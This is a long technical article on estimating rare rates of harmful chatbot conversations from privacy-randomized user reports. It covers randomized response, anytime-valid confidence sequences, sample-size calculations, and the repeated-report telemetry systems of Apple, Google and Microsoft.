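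λ has a subscript because a constant stake gives a poor sequence. With constant λ and r, the margin never falls below λ/(8r). In the example that is 10 percentage points, so even from infinitely many reports one could conclude only that a true rate of 20% is above 10%. The ranges implied by Wald's tests have the same defect. Waudby-Smith and colleagues avoid it by shrinking the stake as reports come in. They set λ at report t to the smaller of 1 and √(8 ln(1/α)/(t ln(t + 1))). Apart from factors that change even more slowly, the margin then shrinks in proportion to √(ln t / t), which is only a little slower than the 1/√t of an ordinary interval.

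An analyst who needs an answer on a single date, after n reports, can get a narrower interval with a constant stake of √(8 ln(1/α)/n). If r is the same for every report, the margin is √(ln(1/α)/(2n))/r, which is the classical margin from Hoeffding's inequality divided by r. No method could make privacy widen the margin much less than this. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright showed in 2013 that, for ε up to 1, the typical error under local differential privacy can't shrink faster than in proportion to 1/(ε√n). Halving a small ε therefore requires about four times as many reports for the same error.

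The subscripts on r allow the truth probability to differ between reports. A developer could lower it midway if a regulator demanded more privacy, and users could choose their own level. The probability for each report may depend on all earlier reports, but not on the flag that the lottery will protect. If users chose more privacy after a harmful conversation than after a harmless one, the inequality would no longer hold.

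### When the flag rate changes

The bound above assumes that every conversation has the same chance of drawing a flag, which is rarely true of a deployed model. Because the stakes shrink over time, the estimate also gives more weight to early reports. If the flag rate changed, the formula would describe an average weighted toward the first users.

For a changing rate, Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore return to constant stakes but use infinitely many gamblers, each with a different λ. The values of λ follow a bell curve centered on zero. Gamblers with positive λ bet that the rate is higher than the analyst supposes, and those with negative λ bet that it is lower. If no gambler can expect to gain, then neither can the group as a whole, so Ville's inequality applies to the group's average wealth. Solving as before gives a two-sided range for the running average rate:

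f̂ ± (1/(rtβ)) × √( ((tβ² + 1)/2) × ln(√(tβ² + 1)/α) )

Here t is the number of reports, and β is half the standard deviation of the bell curve. With r = 1, meaning no randomization, the formula gives the same range as Robbins's method. The formula requires that the flags be independent and that r stay constant. It also holds when the analyst treats the flags as fixed numbers in any order instead of random draws, so that only the coin tosses are random.

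The guarantee holds for any β, but the width of the range depends on it. To make the range as narrow as possible after about t₀ reports, Waudby-Smith and colleagues set

β = √( (−2 ln α + ln(1 − 2 ln α)) / t₀ )

which is about 2.82/√t₀ for 95% coverage. The half-width is then about 1.52/(r√t) at that moment. The fixed-time Hoeffding interval has a half-width of 1.36/(r√t), so permission to look at any time costs about 12% in width, or a quarter more reports. The formula also shows what happens at other times:

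| Reports received | Half-width as a multiple of 1/(r√t) |
|---|---|
| t₀/100 | 4.54 |
| t₀/10 | 1.93 |
| t₀ | 1.52 |
| 10 × t₀ | 1.62 |
| 100 × t₀ | 1.78 |

Tuning for too late a date is much worse than tuning for too early a date. A developer who might have to act in the first week should choose t₀ to match the number of reports that week, since this makes the range only 7% wider once there are ten times as many reports. With ε = 1 and t₀ = 100,000, the range is ±1.04 percentage points after 100,000 reports and ±0.35 points after a million. The developer must choose β before seeing the data, because choosing a new β every morning to get the narrowest range would bring back the problem of repeated looks.

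A developer who only wants to know when the flag rate exceeds a limit can use a one-sided version, which replaces the last logarithm with ln(1 + √(tβ² + 1)/(2α)). At the moment for which it is best tuned, its margin is about 1.39/(r√t), 8% smaller than that of the two-sided version.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues allow the truth probability r to adapt to past reports, or the flag rate to change, but not both at once. They attribute this to the difficulty of combining settings that vary over time with a target that also varies. In their estimate for a constant flag rate, each report has weight rᵢλᵢ. If the flag rate changed and a developer raised r from 0.46 to 0.76 halfway through, the bound would apply to an average that gives later conversations more weight, rather than to the plain average. The simplest solution is to keep r fixed. Alternatively, Howard and colleagues' more general bounds,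 which allow the amount of noise to differ between observations, appear to work if the analyst corrects each report by its own r before averaging.

### Narrower ranges when "yes" reports are rare

Both formulas allow for the largest variance the reports could have. A yes-or-no report that is "yes" with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, and Hoeffding's inequality allows for that case regardless of the data. If nearly all reports are "no", they vary much less, and a method that detects this can give a narrower range.

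Rare flags do not by themselves make "yes" reports rare, because the coin tosses produce "yes" reports of their own. When almost nobody has anything to flag, p is close to (1 − r)/2, and the standard deviation of a report is √(1 − r²) times its worst-case value. The possible gain therefore depends on the privacy level:

| ε | r | "Yes" reports if there are no flags | Best possible width, relative to worst case | Reports needed, relative to worst case |
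|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 27% | 89% | 79% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 12% | 65% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 2% | 27% | 7% |

These are limits for large samples, since a method that estimates the variance from the data loses some precision by doing so. At ε = 1 the gain is small because the coin tosses keep the reports fairly evenly mixed. At ε = 4 an analyst who uses the worst-case formula could collect about fourteen times as many reports as necessary.

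The worst-case formula can also understate how much privacy reduces precision. Waudby-Smith and colleagues point out that at ε = 4 their interval is almost the same as the Hoeffding interval without privacy, because dividing by 0.96 widens it by only 4%. But both intervals are far too wide for rare events. If one conversation in a thousand draws a flag, the variance of the estimate at ε = 4 is about twenty times what it would be with the true flags. A developer who compared the best available methods with and without privacy would see most of that difference.

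Waudby-Smith and colleagues adapted their variance-sensitive ranges from the non-private ones in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2023). In the private version, the gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ(Z − ζ) after each report. If the candidate rate is right, this factor averages exactly 1, so the method no longer has to subtract λ²/8 to cover the worst case. When the reports vary little, the gambler can also stake more with little risk of ruin. For a confidence sequence, the method averages the money of several gamblers who stake different fractions of the largest amount allowed. The paper's simulations use 30 fractions. The resulting range has no formula, so a computer has to search for the candidate rates that have not been ruled out. A second version has a formula but gives wider ranges in practice.

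The paper's simulations compare all these ranges with ones based on Laplace noise, the most common way to protect numerical data. The phone adds a random number to the score, usually small but occasionally large. The simulations used 90% ranges, ε = 2 and scores that clustered tightly around one-half. The ranges from randomized response were narrower than the Laplace ones in both small and large samples, for single intervals and for confidence sequences. In large samples, the variance-sensitive versions were narrower still. In small samples, the worst-case confidence sequence was narrower than the variance-sensitive one that has a formula.

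According to the paper's formulas, at ε = 2 and a fixed large sample size, the Laplace interval is about 32% wider than the worst-case interval from randomized response, so it needs about 74% more reports to match its width. Randomized response does better because its reports stay between 0 and 1, which limits the gambler's possible losses. It also needs only one bit per report, while a Laplace-noised score usually takes 64. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that when Laplace noise is used, the way computers store decimal numbers can leak information about the original value, and randomized response avoids this problem.

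The simulated gains from adapting to the variance apply less directly to yes-or-no flags. Those gains came partly from a finer grid, which helps when graded scores lie close together but can't help with flags. For flags, any gain has to come from "yes" reports being rare. If about half the reports are "yes", as in the paper's illustration with a two-point grid, adapting to the variance gains nothing.

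The variance-sensitive sequences in the 2023 paper mostly assume a constant rate. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (Chugg and Ramdas, 2025) derives a variance-sensitive formula for averages that change over time. In their experiments, with samples of up to about a million, it gave the narrowest ranges of any such formula they had found. The paper is not about privacy, but the formula works for any data between fixed limits, including randomized reports. With r fixed, an analyst could compute the range for the average report, subtract (1 − r)/2 from both ends and divide by r.

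### Comparing two versions of a model

A developer may care more about whether a new version of the model has raised the flag rate than about the rate itself. Waudby-Smith and colleagues show how to test this while users are still sending reports. Suppose the app assigns each conversation to the old or the new version with equal probability. The phone combines the flag and the version into a single score: 1 for a "yes" under the new version, 0 for a "yes" under the old one and one-half for any "no". The average score is one-half plus a quarter of the new version's flag rate minus the old version's, so it exceeds one-half when the new version has the higher rate. The phone rounds each score of one-half to 0 or 1 by a coin toss and then runs the usual lottery, so the report hides both the flag and the version.

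To recover the difference, the analyst subtracts one-half and multiplies by four, which also multiplies the margin of error by four. The comparison therefore needs sixteen times as many reports as estimating a single rate with the same margin. A company that assigns the versions itself knows which one each user had, so it gains little by hiding this. It could instead keep a separate confidence sequence for each version and subtract one from the other. With equal numbers of reports and 95% coverage overall, the range for the difference would be about a quarter narrower.

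Waudby-Smith and colleagues illustrate the test with a simulation in which the effect of a treatment changes over time. The running average effect turned from negative to positive at observation 618, but the lower bound did not rise above zero until observation 1,654, which was 1,036 observations later. The effect on new subjects must have turned positive well before observation 618, because it first had to offset the negative effects at the start, so the full delay was longer. The simulated effect was very large, approaching 0.9 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference. A single simulated run can't show how long detection usually takes, but smaller effects would take longer. The paper leaves methods for detecting the moment of a change to future work.

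### Medians and other quantiles

If users give graded scores, an average severity of 0.02 could mean that every conversation was slightly unpleasant or that 2% were as bad as possible. A quantile, such as the severity that 99% of conversations stay below, can distinguish between these cases. Cai, Hu and Wu (2026) construct private confidence sequences for quantiles in *Asymptotic Anytime-Valid Quantile Inference under Local Differential Privacy*, which expands a 2025 conference paper.

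In the 2023 method, a phone never sends its score. The analyst starts with a guess x and asks one phone whether its score is at or below x. The phone answers through the lottery with truth probability r, so the formula for ε is the same as for a flag. The analyst lowers x a little after a "yes" and raises it after a "no", then asks the next phone about the new x. The sizes of the upward and downward steps depend on the quantile she wants. The steps shrink as answers accumulate, and the average of all the guesses approaches that quantile.

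The margin of error is harder to find, because it depends on how closely the scores cluster around the quantile, and the analyst never sees the scores. Cai and colleagues solve this by running many searches side by side, each with its own share of the users. The analyst can then use the spread among the searches to measure how uncertain the combined estimate is, without asking users anything more. For this to work, the number of searches has to grow over time, but slowly enough that each one gets many answers. The main simulations used 48 searches for the first million records and only a few more by five million.

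These ranges have a weaker guarantee than the ones for flag rates because they are asymptotic confidence sequences, which *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) introduced. Their widths approach those of a true confidence sequence as data accumulate. Cai and colleagues also prove, under a further condition on how fast the number of searches grows, that the chance of never missing approaches 95% if monitoring starts late enough. Neither result gives a number of reports after which the 95% can be relied on. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) cautions against confusing asymptotic sequences with exact ones that start late, since an exact sequence keeps its stated guarantee from its first range onward.

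Cai and colleagues offer simulations instead of a proof for finite samples. For each setting, they ran 2,000 repetitions of up to five million records, with r between 0.25 and 1. The share of runs in which a 95% range ever missed the true quantile stayed close to 5% or below. In a separate check, the share rose slightly above 5% when the number of searches grew most slowly.

They also compared median salaries in two American regions, using data from the 2018 American Community Survey, and started monitoring after 100 usable records per region. Every run found a difference, but 3% to 4.5% of runs, depending on r, showed the higher median salary in the wrong region. In simulated comparisons where monitoring started after 1,500 usable records per group, no run got the direction wrong. The later start may explain this, though the data also differed in other ways.

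Randomizing the reports also increases the variance much more for extreme quantiles than for the median. Setting r = 1/2 multiplies the variance of an estimated median by 4 and that of an estimated 99th percentile by about 77, according to the formula that Cai and colleagues derive. As with rare flags, this happens because few conversations have scores near the top, and the random answers outnumber them. A developer who can name a severity that counts as unacceptable can instead ask whether each conversation exceeded it. The answer is a flag, so the exact confidence sequences hold from the first report.

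## A monitoring design for a harm that occurs once in a thousand conversations

Turning these bounds into a monitoring system requires deciding whom to ask, what to ask them, and which result should lead to action. No AI developer appears to run such a system on randomized reports, so the design below combines published methods. It assumes that a chatbot's users flag one conversation in a thousand and that the developer wants to know that rate to within 0.05 percentage points.

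### Why one in a thousand

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. An article in the newspaper City AM, *ChatGPT*, put the first group at roughly 560,000 people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimates that 0.01% of all messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

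To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, asked outside clinicians to check its definitions, and used a detection system to estimate how common the conversations were in real traffic. It acknowledges that catching a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false alarms, and that the estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. Some users also fall into more than one category.

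The figures measure how often users show distress, not how often the chatbot replies harmfully. If it mishandled one in ten conversations in which a user showed suicidal intent, the harm rate would be a tenth of the rate of such conversations. One in a thousand is therefore a realistic rate for dangerous situations, but probably a high one for cases where the model makes them worse.

### Collecting the reports

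Each day the company draws users at random, giving each a chance proportional to the number of conversations they had that day. It can count conversations without reading them. The app then picks one of the user's conversations from that day at random and asks its question about it, so every conversation is equally likely to be picked. If every user had the same chance of being drawn, a user's only conversation of the day would be twenty times as likely to be picked as any one conversation of a user who had twenty, and the result would not be a rate per conversation.

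To target questions at users who look vulnerable, the company would first have to find out who they are. Targeting also doesn't always save data. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) compared rules for choosing which test questions to put to a language model when the evaluator wants a confidence sequence for its accuracy. On some of their synthetic datasets, picking questions uniformly at random did better than rules that adapted to earlier answers.

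The phone counts silence as a "no", runs the lottery, and sends one report. The app never asks that person again, because each further report would reveal more about them. The examples below use ε = 2, so the phone copies the flag 76% of the time, and about 12% of phones with nothing to flag send a "yes".

Peter Kairouz and colleagues showed in 2014 that randomized response preserves as much information about a yes-or-no answer as any method can at a given ε, so a cleverer way of randomizing the answer would not reduce the number of reports needed. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) restates this result. The company has to keep only two totals, the number of reports and the number of "yes" reports, and it can recompute the range for the flag rate as often as it likes.

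### Alarm, clearance or neither

Suppose the limit is a flag rate of 0.15%. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound rises above 0.15% and clears the model when the upper bound falls below it. Until then, the result is undecided. A model with a true flag rate of 0.1% or 0.2% is 0.05 percentage points from the limit, so the developer needs about that much precision.

With a 95% confidence sequence and a constant flag rate, the chance that the monitor ever gives a wrong verdict is at most 5%. Ordinary intervals can even produce contradictory verdicts. In *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*, Pace and Salvan (2020) simulated 10,000 series of yes-or-no data for each of three true rates and recomputed a standard 95% interval as each sample grew from 100 to 4,000. In about 12% of the series, at least two intervals did not overlap, and in more than 40% at least one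 interval missed the true rate. A company using such intervals could clear a model one month and raise an alarm about it the next, although nothing had changed. With a confidence sequence, this can happen only if one of the intervals misses the true rate.

An auditor could also draw a separate sample of users and compute a second confidence sequence. Pace and Salvan show that if both parties use 95% sequences on independent data about the same rate, all of their ranges will overlap with at least 90% probability. Ranges that persistently failed to overlap would suggest that the two parties were not measuring the same rate.

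*Post-Audit Mirage* applies the same three-way rule to updates of AI agents, using true outcomes without privacy noise. It divides the permitted error among groups of users. An update passes only if every group's upper bound is within the limit, and it fails if any group's lower bound exceeds it. The limit was 15%, and the 18 simulated settings differed in how far the true rate was from the limit, how rare the affected group was and how many outcomes were missing. Within 20,000 attempted observations, a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality gave reliable verdicts in four settings, and a method designed for yes-or-no data did so in nine. The Hoeffding monitor was still undecided in about 70% of runs at that point, but there were almost no wrong verdicts. The main risk of such a rule is never reaching a verdict, and a harm that occurs once in a thousand conversations is much rarer than those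 in the simulation.

### A range for yes-or-no reports

The method that settled nine settings is the beta-binomial confidence sequence. Let θ be the probability that a report is a "yes". If s of the first n reports say "yes", the probability of that result under a candidate value θ is

C(n, s) × θ^s × (1 − θ)^(n−s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s reports out of n. The analyst averages this probability over all possible values of θ, using weights that she fixed in advance, and calls the average q. She keeps a candidate as long as its own probability is at least 5% of q. The weights follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, which gives the method its name.

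If all values of θ have equal weight, q is simply 1/(n + 1), and the analyst keeps θ as long as

(n + 1) × C(n, s) × θ^s × (1 − θ)^(n−s) ≥ 0.05

This is again a bet against each candidate. According to a formula in *Performance of Test Supermartingale Confidence Intervals for the Success Probability* (2017), the left-hand side is 1 divided by the money of a gambler who started with $1. Before each report, the gambler estimates the chance of a "yes" and bets according to that estimate. To calculate it, the gambler adds one to the number of "yes" reports so far, then divides by the total number of reports so far plus two. The analyst discards a candidate once the gambler has more than $20.

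At ε = 2, θ is 0.119 if nobody has anything to flag. If four of the first ten reports are "yes", the left-hand side is 0.22 and the analyst keeps this candidate. If five are, it is 0.035, and she can conclude that some users have flagged something.

The rule can also be read as Bayesian, with the weights as a prior belief about θ. The analyst keeps each value whose probability density after seeing the data is at least 5% of what it was before. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) proves that such ranges are valid at every look for any prior that gives some weight to every value. The prior does not have to be right, though a poor one makes the range wider.

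A computer can quickly find the two ends of the range numerically, since there is no formula for them. The analyst then converts each end into a flag rate with the same correction as in Warner's estimate. At ε = 2, she subtracts 0.1192, the share of all reports that are "yes" because of a coin toss, and divides by 0.7616, the truth probability. She replaces a negative lower bound with zero. The conversion doesn't weaken the guarantee, because each value of θ corresponds to exactly one flag rate.

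Suppose the company has received 7 million reports and 839,752 of them say "yes". Coin tosses alone would have produced about 834,420, so the surplus is only about 5,300. With weights concentrated near the limit, the range for θ runs from 11.959% to 12.034%, which converts to a flag rate between 0.051% and 0.149%. The upper bound is just below 0.15%, so the monitor gives clearance. Because the surplus is so small, a faulty lottery could easily reverse this verdict. If the phones' coin came up "yes" 50.5% of the time instead of 50%, the estimated flag rate would rise by about 0.16 percentage points, more than the flag rate itself.

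The weights in this example follow a beta distribution centered on the limit, with a standard deviation equivalent to 0.05 percentage points of the flag rate. They have the same effect as starting with 730,000 imaginary reports. Concentrated weights make the monitor more sensitive to small differences from the limit, but slower to notice a large one. The next table shows when an alarm would come at ε = 2 if the share of "yes" reports always matched its expected value:

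| Weights | Reports before an alarm, true flag rate 0.2% | Same, true flag rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all values of θ | 17 million | 44,000 |
| Concentrated near the limit | 6.7 million | 115,000 |
| Half of each | 7.9 million | 47,000 |

The analyst can average the two sets of weights without dividing the 5% error between them, because the average is itself a set of weights. This combination seems the best choice for a harm that could rise either gradually or suddenly, since it loses little in either case.

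The beta-binomial sequence assumes a constant flag rate. If the rate drifts, the company can use the variance-sensitive formula of Chugg and Ramdas, which covers the running average rate. When the company releases a new version of the model, it should start a new sequence, because millions of old reports would otherwise hide a change in the rate. Each new sequence has its own chance of error. To keep the total at 5% across ten versions, the company could allow 0.5% for each, which would require about 55% more reports per version.

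### How many reports it takes

The number of reports needed for a half-width w is approximately

n = k² × p(1 − p) / (r²w²)

where p is the expected share of "yes" reports and k is the number of standard errors that the range extends to each side. For an ordinary 95% interval, k is 1.96. For a confidence sequence that adapts to the variance, Howard and colleagues found that k is about 3.0 at the sample size for which the analyst tuned it. At ε = 2 and a flag rate of 0.1%, p is 0.12, so p(1 − p)/r² is about 0.18. Dividing by 0.0005² gives 728,000, and multiplying by k² gives 2.8 million reports for a single look and 6.7 million for the confidence sequence. The Hoeffding-type sequence replaces p(1 − p) with its largest possible value of one-quarter.

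Reports needed for a 95% range of ±0.05 percentage points at a flag rate of 0.1%:

| Privacy | One look at a fixed sample size | Variance-adaptive confidence sequence, at its best-tuned moment | Hoeffding-type confidence sequence, at its best-tuned moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15,000 | 37,000 | 9.2 million |
| ε = 4 | 0.31 million | 0.74 million | 9.9 million |
| ε = 2 | 2.8 million | 6.7 million | 16 million |
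| ε = 1 | 14 million | 34 million | 43 million |

These figures are approximate. Those for the variance-adaptive sequence assume the variance is known, and a method that estimates it from the data needs somewhat more reports. The figures without privacy are the roughest, because 15,000 conversations would contain only about 15 flags, too few for a bell curve to approximate well.

Being able to check the results at any time multiplies the number of reports needed by 2.4, while randomizing the reports for privacy at ε = 2 multiplies it by about 180. As before, adapting to the variance helps most when ε is large.

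A product with 800 million users could supply the 6.7 million reports needed at ε = 2 from less than 1% of its users. If the company asked half a million people a day, one measurement would take two weeks at ε = 2 and about ten weeks at ε = 1. Since the app asks each person only once, 800 million users would be enough for nearly 120 measurements at ε = 2 or 23 at ε = 1.

A chatbot with 200,000 users can't do this. If all of them sent a report at ε = 2, the range would be about ±0.29 percentage points, almost three times the flag rate. At ε = 4, it would be about ±0.10 points. Its operator could still detect a tenfold rise to 1%, which takes about 47,000 reports with the combined weights, but could not show that a rate of 0.1% was below a limit of 0.15%.

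Even a large company runs short of users when it wants separate figures for different groups. A country with 1% of the 800 million users would need 6.7 million reports from its 8 million users. Separate ranges for ten countries at ε = 2 would take 67 million reports, or about 104 million for all ten ranges to be correct at once with 95% probability. Measuring ten types of harm would take just as many, since each person answers only one question. The company could instead ask a single question about any harmful reply, but then it couldn't tell from an alarm which type of harm had caused it.

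Rarer harms require even more reports. To measure a flag rate of 0.01% to within ±0.005 percentage points, the same relative precision, the number of reports needed without randomization rises tenfold to about 370,000. With randomized reports at ε = 2, it rises a hundredfold to about 670 million, because the coin tosses add the same amount of noise however rare the harm is. The same numbers apply if the harm occurs once in a thousand conversations but only one user in ten answers, because the phones record a missing answer as a "no".

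### Who sets the terms, and when

The developer should not choose ε alone, because it could benefit from a value that is too large or too small. A large ε reduces the number of reports needed but gives users less privacy. A very small ε gives them more privacy but makes the range so wide that the monitor may never raise an alarm. An outside auditor or a regulator could set ε after hearing from users, and the developer could publish it with the number of reports it expects to collect, so that anyone can work out what the monitor can detect. Waudby-Smith and colleagues' method lets users choose their own privacy levels, but not when the flag rate changes over time, so this design uses one level for everyone.

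Setting the limit requires a judgment about how much harm is tolerable, which statistics cannot determine. Someone other than the developer, such as the regulator or auditor, should set it with advice from people who know the harm well, which for self-harm means clinicians. These experts should also help write the question, though experts do not always agree on which replies are harmful. When clinicians rated model responses for OpenAI, they agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. The developer can test different wordings of the question on a small group of users first, as long as it leaves their answers out of the monitoring data.

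All of this has to happen before the first report arrives. The weights must be set by then because *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) states the guarantee only for a prior that does not depend on the data. The wording of the question defines the flag rate, so if the company changed the wording halfway, the running average would mix answers to two different questions. Changing ε halfway causes a similar problem when the flag rate is also changing.

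The bounds don't depend on the limit, so if every range contains the true flag rate, a comparison with any limit is correct, even one chosen after monitoring began. But a developer who has seen a range of 0.12% to 0.22% could then announce a limit of 0.25% and declare that the model had passed. That statement would be true, but monitoring would no longer constrain the developer.

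## Browser and phone telemetry, where the same person reports again and again

The design above asks each person only once, but companies that collect usage statistics from browsers and phones usually want new data from the same devices every day. Google, Apple and Microsoft have each run a large system that collects such data and randomizes it on the device. Repeated reports weaken the privacy guarantee, and the usual way to prevent this reduces how much information each report adds.

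### How privacy loss adds up

Suppose a phone sends a report every day for thirty days at ε = 1 and randomizes each report independently. If the flag is the same every day, each "yes" report multiplies an observer's odds that the flag is "yes" by e, about 2.7, and each "no" divides them by the same number. Thirty "yes" reports would multiply the odds by e³⁰, about ten trillion, so the guarantee for the whole month is only ε = 30. In general, k reports at ε each have a combined guarantee of kε.

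Thirty identical reports are unlikely, but a typical month of reports still usually reveals the flag. Each report matches the flag with a probability of 73%, so about 22 reports match and 8 do not. The 14 extra matches multiply the odds by e¹⁴, which turns a one-in-a-thousand suspicion into near certainty. A simple majority vote over the thirty reports also recovers the flag more than 99% of the time.

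The total grows more slowly under a weaker guarantee, which may fail with some small probability δ. Gaikwad (2025), in *AlignDP*, gives the standard formula for this case:

total ε ≤ ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

If someone sends daily reports at ε = 0.1 for a year, their total ε is 36.5 by simple addition, but only about 14 by the advanced composition formula with δ at one in a million. For thirty reports at ε = 1, the formula gives about 80, which is worse than the simple sum of 30.

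Apple's system lets each user's total privacy loss grow with every report. It collects data such as which emoji people type, which new words they use and which websites drain their batteries. Apple's overview, *Differential Privacy*, gives ε = 2 for one daily report on the types of health data people edit, and ε = 4 for one or two daily reports on most other features. Two daily reports at ε = 4 each can add up to 240 in thirty days, from one feature alone. Apple acknowledges that many reports from one user could in theory reveal that user's activity, so it limits the number of reports per day and attaches no identifiers to them.

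According to Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, the server also discards network addresses and any links between records as soon as the records arrive. The formal guarantee is "event-level", so it protects a single typed emoji but not a person's habits. If the links are gone, someone who steals the database can use only one report at a time, and the relevant privacy loss is the ε = 4 of a single report. But users have to trust Apple's server to discard the links. Having an independent party shuffle the reports can reduce how much they have to trust Apple.

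Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked out Apple's settings from the software before Apple published them (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017). Each item had an ε of 1 or 2, but the settings for the first four features allowed a total ε of 16 a day. The actual maximum was 6 on a Mac, where one feature was not yet active, and 14 on an iPhone. The system renewed the allowance daily, with no lifetime limit. Unused allowance carried over, so someone who typed no emoji for twenty days could then send twenty emoji reports within two days.

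Apple has since extended the technique to its AI features. According to MacStories, Apple polls randomly chosen devices on whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on them, and each device sends back a noisy answer. Only users who have agreed to share device analytics take part.

### Randomizing once and reusing the answer

Google's engineers instead put a lifetime limit on what a browser could reveal about an unchanging setting. Google wanted to know which malicious programs were changing people's homepages in Chrome. Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), in *RAPPOR*, describe how it collected homepages daily from about 14 million users who had opted in to sending statistics. The browser first converts the homepage's address into a string of 128 bits, in which normally two are 1 and the rest are 0. It then randomizes the string in two layers:

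1. With probability f, the browser replaces a bit with a coin toss. It does this once for each homepage, stores the resulting string and never goes back to the true one.
2. For every report, the browser randomizes the stored string again. It sends a 1 with probability q where the stored bit is 1, and with probability p where the stored bit is 0.

Storing a random answer and reusing it is called memoization. An observer who averages years of reports can learn the stored string, but the first layer has already randomized that string. With Chrome's settings for homepages (f = 0.75, q = 0.75, p = 0.5), a single report has an ε of 0.53, and the lifetime total for one homepage can't exceed 2.04. Randomizing the true answer independently for each of thirty reports, at 0.53 each, would raise that limit to 16. The second layer randomizes each report because an unchanging 128-bit string would work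 like a serial number and let someone track the browser.

At these settings, the system could at best detect homepages that more than 0.1% of respondents used. It found 31 unexpected ones.

The lifetime limit assumes that the value stays the same. If a user keeps switching between two homepages, an observer can eventually learn both stored strings. If the browser reported the user's age in days, it would need a new stored answer every day, and memoization would not help. Erlingsson and colleagues point out that people with several devices also send several independently randomized answers to the same question.

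Each setting the browser reports on also has its own limit. A configuration file from Chromium (2015), the open-source project behind Chrome, lists dozens of measurements. At the file's most common noise level, the formulas of Erlingsson and colleagues give an ε of about 2 per report and 4.4 over a lifetime. Ten such measurements would allow a lifetime total of 44.

Chrome no longer uses RAPPOR. Kochi (2018) deleted the code that collected RAPPOR data on two older web features in *Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code*, because Chrome's engineers had switched to another measurement system. According to the forum post *Differential privacy code removed from Chromium*, the developers finished removing the RAPPOR code in February, apparently of 2021. The poster found no announcement or explanation. Around then, Google wrote that it was still expanding its use of differential privacy in other products,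 including Maps.

Gaikwad proposes using RAPPOR for data from language models, but only for common events. In the simulation, the system suppresses any category rarer than 1%, so it would hide a harm that occurs once in a thousand conversations.

Microsoft wanted to know how many seconds people spent in each Windows app. Memoization alone fails because the number is different almost every time. Each new number would have its own stored answer, and an observer could average these answers to learn that someone uses an app for about an hour a day. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017) solves this by rounding the numbers.

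In the simplest version of their method, the device rounds every number to zero or the maximum. At setup it draws a random threshold between the two and keeps it. It rounds usage at or above the threshold up and usage below it down, then sends the random bit it stored for the rounded value. Usage at a quarter of the maximum has a 25% chance of getting a threshold that rounds it up, so the average over many people stays correct, and the rounding adds nothing to the error bound. If a person's usage drifts between 60 and 70 minutes, it will usually stay on one side of the threshold, and the device will keep sending the same bit.

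Microsoft collected these bits every six hours at ε = 1. The device also flipped each stored bit with 20% probability before sending it. Ding and colleagues state that this lowers ε to 0.686 for a single round, although their formula gives 0.57 for these settings. They report an ε of 1.67 per round for all apps together, however many a person uses, because the total time in six hours is limited. The system started with Windows 10 testers in 2017 and ran on millions of devices. It is unclear from their paper whether Windows still uses it.

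### Why memoization suits harm flags badly

Ding and colleagues write that memoization "violates differential privacy", because an observer who sees a device's answer change knows that the underlying value has changed. This matters little for most app usage. In their data on 3 million people over 31 days, more than 2 million people's usage of a given app rounded to the same value every day. But between 1% and 5% of people had patterns that at most one other person shared.

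Nearly all of a person's harm flags are "no", so the sensitive information is when the flag changes to "yes". A phone with memoization would store one randomized answer to send for "no" and another for "yes". At ε = 1, the two answers would differ on 61% of phones. An observer would see one of those phones send the same answer for weeks, then a different one on the day the chatbot encouraged its owner to self-harm.

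Flipping the stored answer 20% of the time, as Microsoft did, gives some protection. A changed answer is then four times as likely on a day with a "yes" flag as on any other day, so seeing one multiplies the observer's odds by four. A second bad day can multiply them by four again, so the privacy losses add up just as they did without memoization.

### One million people are not thirty million reports

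Memoization also breaks an assumption behind the confidence sequences of Waudby-Smith and colleagues, which require the phone to toss fresh coins for every report. Suppose a million people report daily for thirty days, and each phone keeps sending one stored answer. The company receives 30 million reports, but the phones have tossed coins only a million times. If by chance slightly too many phones stored a "yes", the same surplus appears in the data every day, and averaging over days can't remove it.

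A bound that assumes 30 million independent reports is therefore too narrow by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. At ε = 1, the Hoeffding-type confidence sequence would have a half-width of 0.06 percentage points at the time it is best tuned for, but the correct half-width is 0.33. The chance surplus of stored "yes" answers typically shifts the estimate by 0.096 points, so on the thirtieth day the supposed 95% range would miss the true flag rate about half the time.

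A second layer of randomness helps, because part of the noise is then fresh. If ρ is the correlation between two reports from the same person, T reports from each of N people carry as much information as

NT / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent reports. With ρ = 1, as in the example, this is just N. Applying Chromium's most common noise level to a single harm flag gives a ρ of 0.2, so the 30 million reports would count as 4.4 million. A million people could never count as more than 5 million, even if they reported forever.

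The phones could toss fresh coins every day instead, but then the privacy losses add up in full. This table compares the options for a million people over thirty days, with a flag rate of about 0.1%:

| What each phone does | Total ε for the month | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reports daily at ε = 1 with fresh coins | 30 | 0.018 |
| Sends one stored answer daily, at ε = 1 | 1, if the flag never changes | 0.096 |
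| Reports once, at ε = 1 | 1 | 0.096 |
| Reports daily at ε = 1/30 with fresh coins | 1 | 0.55 |

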